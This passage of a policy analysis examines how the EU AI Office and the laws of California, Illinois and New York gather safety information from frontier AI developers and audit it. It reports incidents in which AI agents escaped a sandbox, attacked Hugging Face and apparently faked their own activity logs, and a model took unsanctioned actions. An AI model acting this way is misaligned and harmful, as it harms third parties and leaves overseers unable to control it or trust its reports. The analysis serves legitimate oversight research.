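The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" mainly by purpose, as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. This definition adapts to new methods better than a fixed list would, but it leaves the developer to judge first what is necessary. The Code doesn't specify how much of a model's internals an evaluator should see or which models require such access. One developer could offer activations and retraining, another only a text interface, and both could call their access appropriate. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three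 access levels partly to fill this gap.

The developer also chooses its evaluators, provided they meet the Code's conditions. Gujarat's pollution audits were legally required and done by qualified auditors too, but the auditors still reported what suited the plants that hired them.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them by then.

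One set of requests covered safety and security, including protection of the models, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not initially name any recipients. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the recipients.

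It isn't entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, and under Article 91 of the Act a developer "shall" supply the information requested. But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. The rules for general-purpose models don't distinguish between simple and binding requests, so Mondaq is probably right, though a company that wanted to resist might challenge that reading.

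By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab48 reports that these replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq gives that figure for the requests about training data and copyright, so it is unclear how many companies answered questions about safety.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or an evaluation under Article 92, and it has kept the replies private. The AI Office may have learned a great deal from the requests, but the public has found out almost nothing about any particular model.

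### Who can judge the answers

Even a €600 million fine may do little to deter developers from giving misleading information if the AI Office rarely detects it. By the earlier formula, if the Office investigated half of all replies and detected 2% of the false ones it investigated, the expected penalty would be at most €6 million, compared with €120 million if it detected 40%.

The AI Office is building the expertise to test frontier models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and its scientific panel has 60 experts. According to etailment, the Commission is also developing its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. But the panel members are outside advisers, and it is unclear from these steps how many permanent employees could competently test a frontier model. AISI probably has more practical experience,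 because it started earlier and has run its own tests.

The AI Office can draw on some of AISI's expertise. Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, is free, and several other national institutes use it. The EU and the UK also belong to the same international network of evaluation bodies. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance, which covers choosing tests, getting a model's best performance and keeping logs. Shared tools can save the AI Office time, but its staff will still have to recognise when a developer's explanation doesn't fit the results.

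The AI Office has also opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on the models. An employee who knows that a reply is false could help the AI Office more than a new test environment, but only if they feel safe enough to use the whistleblower channel.

### Does consent bring candour?

Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that companies are more open with a partner than with a body that can punish them. This is plausible, because a company that could be fined for a wrong answer will have its lawyers check every reply and may volunteer nothing the regulator didn't request. By contrast, engineers can discuss half-formed worries with AISI's researchers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, says EU supervision was "very cooperative" before August 2026. That fits the argument, but his firm's clients have an interest in that kind of supervision.

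AISI's published work is better evidence, though mostly about access. Developers have voluntarily given it unreleased models and let it turn off their filters and attack their internal monitors. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra after AISI had published an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra, so one bad result didn't end the relationship. But AISI learned about the July actions and Astra's attacks by running tests, so neither finding shows that a developer told AISI something it would have withheld from an authority with legal powers.

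The AI Office had held those powers for only four months by December, so its lack of comparable findings may be due more to inexperience than to compulsion. Testing the claim properly would require putting the same questions to the same developers under both arrangements and checking the answers against company records, which nobody appears to have done.

### Do developers choose what is seen?

There is stronger evidence that voluntary access leaves gaps where developers want them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without any test by AISI. US policy seems a likelier explanation than retaliation for AISI's recent report of 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5, since Anthropic said it had given the new model to no one outside the US. The case still shows that one decision, whoever made it, could keep AISI from seeing a model at all.

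The EU's copyright requests suggest the same thing about whole companies. More than 30 developers had stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks and hadn't published their training-data summaries. If the replies the Commission was reviewing in October came from these developers, many that had ignored an invitation responded to a formal demand about the summaries. The Act already required the summaries, so the legal duty alone had not been enough to get them.

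Developers keep some choice even under compulsion. They write the documents, decide how fully to answer a vague question and know about records that the AI Office has never heard of. A request for information also can't reveal what the company itself doesn't know. A request to Anthropic or OpenAI on 28 July couldn't have revealed what their models had just done in AISI's runs, because the companies apparently hadn't found out yet.

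## Audit and reporting laws in the United States

Most leading frontier developers are American, but the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The binding rules on safety reporting come from three states. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages between January 2027 and January 2028. All three require developers to tell the state and the public more about their models, but only Illinois requires an outside audit.

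### What developers must disclose in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally, and follow it
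- publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

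The internal-use summaries partly address the problem Kwon and Casper described, because a state office learns something about models the public can't use. But the developer writes the summary and chooses its contents, and the public never sees it. Legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosures late in the process, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

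California does little to check what developers disclose under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to review the other documents or give it power to demand logs, question staff or test a model. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years, but nobody has to compare the two versions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

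SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. A developer is not liable for a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception seems fair to companies that make honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure on the chain of thought. Whether a mistake was reasonable depends on how carefully the company had checked, and the state would need internal records to judge that.

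Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. Even if the state audited every report and caught every lie (*a* = *d* = 1 in the earlier formula), a single false statement would still be profitable if it gained the developer more than $1 million. Companies may well worry more about the publicity than the penalty, which is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a year's revenue.

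The state is most likely to learn of a false report from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the disclosure, and share disclosures with directors every quarter.

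Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticises this definition for excluding thousands of other staff, as well as freelancers and outside partners. An older California law partly fills this gap by protecting employees in any role who report a violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report a published statement she knew was false, but she would have less protection if she reported a dangerous practice that broke no rule.

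### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control
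- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every clause except the one on deception requires actual harm, so a developer whose weights were stolen would have nothing to report under the weights clause unless someone was hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that lawmakers had weakened the duty to report hacking (*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

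Goyal and colleagues state that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported, because SB 53 covers only death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They cite a Mission Local report that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, took the same position at the August hearing, saying that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

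The exemption in California's AI law covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was designed to test hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore imprecise when it states that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, the test setting would not clearly excuse OpenAI from reporting it.

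It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Mission Local reports that they faked parts of their own activity logs, which fits the mismatched entries METR found in some transcripts, but METR found little reasoning about hiding from people. The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An unsupervised attack by 700 agents on another company is some evidence of that, but much of the attack didn't depend on deceiving OpenAI. Snow spoke on 10 August, 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so he may not have known about the altered logs.

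Goyal and colleagues are probably right about how California applied its law, but the law's text can be read another way. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack and could argue for that other reading in court. Goyal and colleagues' argument covers only California and doesn't settle whether the EU's separate duty to report serious incidents applied.

A mandatory report might have added little about the attack. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day, two weeks before a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. The state's form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Mandatory reporting could have mattered more for the earlier warnings, such as the message-board activity that OpenAI staff saw in May. Those events injured nobody,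 so only the deception clause could have covered them.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. KQED asked how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. The totals won't show this, because they exclude any escape that falls outside the definition of an incident.

### Illinois' annual audits

In July 2026, the governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act uses California's thresholds for large developers and repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would raise the same doubts. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes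 of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, with no amendments after the Senate's vote.

Each large developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which is how Gujarat's plants kept their auditors compliant. The act requires neither auditor rotation nor backchecks. It also doesn't define "financial interest". The term would cover an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would cover a joint business venture like the one between Accenture and Anthropic.

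The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm might qualify by hiring a few specialists, which would increase the supply of auditors but leave much of the work to people who know little about AI.

Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. "Materials" presumably covers test results and decision records, and an auditor could argue that it covers transcripts. The act doesn't expressly give auditors the right to query a model or interview staff. A developer might therefore provide only documents, and the auditor would have to decide whether that was enough to sign the report.

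The audit also covers only whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency and false statements. If a developer promises in its framework to test a model for a week before release, the auditor can confirm that the testing lasted a week, but doesn't have to judge whether a week was long enough. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so the auditor apparently doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, which gives the auditor a reason to look at some of them.

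Within that scope, the report must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, list the auditors and their conflicts of interest, and explain what information they reviewed and how. Casper and colleagues had asked for this kind of statement about auditors' access and methods.

The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but what they see may also be redacted. This is surprising because reports are usually redacted to keep secrets from competitors, and the act already exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who knows what the developer removed, and its duty of confidentiality may prevent it from telling the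 state.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit done is a violation, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The state can charge developers fees to cover administering the act, and those fees could pay for staff who understand the reports.

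### California's auditor register and New York's RAISE Act

In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also signed two bills about auditors. SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In its analysis of SB 813, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the verifiers as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum, which would go further than Illinois' compliance audit.

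*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. However, neither bill appears to require developers to undergo an assessment, and a company with something to hide has the least reason to volunteer. The register could still be useful if developers in Illinois hired auditors from it, or if customers and insurers began to expect a registered auditor's report.

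New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is closer to SB 53. It requires safety disclosures and reports of incidents within 72 hours, but no outside audit. Levi and colleagues write that New York covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing and sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people instead of 50. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's thresholds closely match those in New York's amended act, so Levi and colleagues may be describing the act before it was amended.

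| Law | Duty to report | Outside check | Access rights | Auditor independence | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Incidents within 15 days; internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months | None required | None for inspectors or auditors | No rules | Up to $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours; similar internal-use summaries | Annual compliance audit | Auditor sees "reasonably necessary" materials; state sees a redacted report | Developer chooses and pays; no financial interest, no pay for results | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
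| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed | Apparently no new duty for developers | Apparently optional | Apparently by agreement | Standards for registered auditors | SB 53 still applies to developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours | None required | None for auditors | No rules | Fines, with enforcement similar to the other states' |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports this common model as the basis for a de facto national standard. A shared definition saves companies from writing three different reports, but a gap in one state's law is likely to appear in the other two.

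### What the federal government can see

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Like AISI in Britain, it can examine only what developers agree to share.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to another voluntary arrangement. The government now reviews frontier models before wide release. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework for these reviews, which was still confidential. They argued that secrecy weakens public accountability, puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and leaves Congress to write AI laws without knowing how the existing reviews work.

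The letter accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts. Publishing the exact tests would let developers prepare for them, but that risk doesn't justify hiding who does the testing, how long the testers have and whether they see a model's reasoning. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a federal review is more like AISI's work or a brief demonstration. Developers may also find the arrangement less voluntary than it sounds, given the White House's reported intervention over AISI's access.

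The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger powers. In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which require a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify, and can ask a federal court to enforce them. It can also order companies to file special reports on their business. An FTC lawyer could use these powers to compare a public safety claim with the company's internal records. SB 53 gives no state inspector the right to do this.

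The FTC investigates possible violations of the law, and a developer may build a dangerous model without committing one. Like the EU's AI Office, the FTC needs staff with enough technical knowledge to request the right records. The agency generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn nothing unless it brings a case or publishes a report.

Congress could create a national audit requirement. On 23 July 2026, a House member introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose full title includes independent evaluation and reporting. Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal in late November, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A federal law could replace parts of the state laws. Illinois lets developers follow a federal rule instead of its own act only if the rule requires substantially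 equivalent audits and incident reports. A federal law that overrode state laws without requiring audits would leave outsiders with less information than they can now expect to receive from 2028.

### Is disclosure enough without audits?

California considered mandatory audits before Illinois did. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required leading developers to undergo an annual audit, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener left audits out of SB 53. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. An annual audit might have found that managers missed the warnings of May and June, but quite possibly only after the attack.

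One reason to require only disclosure is that audits are expensive and developers' staff must spend time answering questions. A hypothetical thorough audit that took ten specialists a year and cost $5 million would use 1% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, but 0.025% for one with $20 billion. These burdens are a reasonable argument for exempting small developers, as Illinois does, or for simpler audits of those near the threshold, but they are a much weaker argument in the case of the largest companies.

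Immature standards are a more serious problem. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Goyal and colleagues cite research that found no clearly defined standards for an effective AI audit. Two auditors could therefore examine the same company and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule. A compliance audit reduces this problem because it compares a company's conduct with its own written promises. Auditors can check whether a promised test took place without agreeing on which test is best. But a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

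Experienced auditors are also scarce, and a legal deadline won't produce more of them by itself. If every large developer needs an auditor by 2028, some may hire whoever is available, and a weak audit could reassure the public more than it should. Newsom raised a similar concern in his veto message for SB 1047, writing that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

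But few firms will train auditors if nobody has to hire them. Illinois passed its law about a year and a half before the audit requirement begins, which gives firms some time to recruit. Checking records of decisions and tests also requires more common skills than searching a model for hidden dangers, so ordinary auditors could do much of that work while specialists handle the technical questions.

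Disclosure also has value without an audit. Published frameworks let researchers notice when a company drops a commitment, and false statements create a legal risk that grows if an employee speaks out. But these checks work best on claims that outsiders can compare with other information. METR found some of the flaws in Anthropic's employee survey by corresponding with the company, which ordinary readers can't do.

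Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial in 2027 would show how long the work takes and which records are missing. If developers published the results, auditors could start to agree on methods before the first compulsory reports. A developer that keeps its trial private would still learn what an auditor is likely to find, and could fix any problems or rewrite its promises before 2028.
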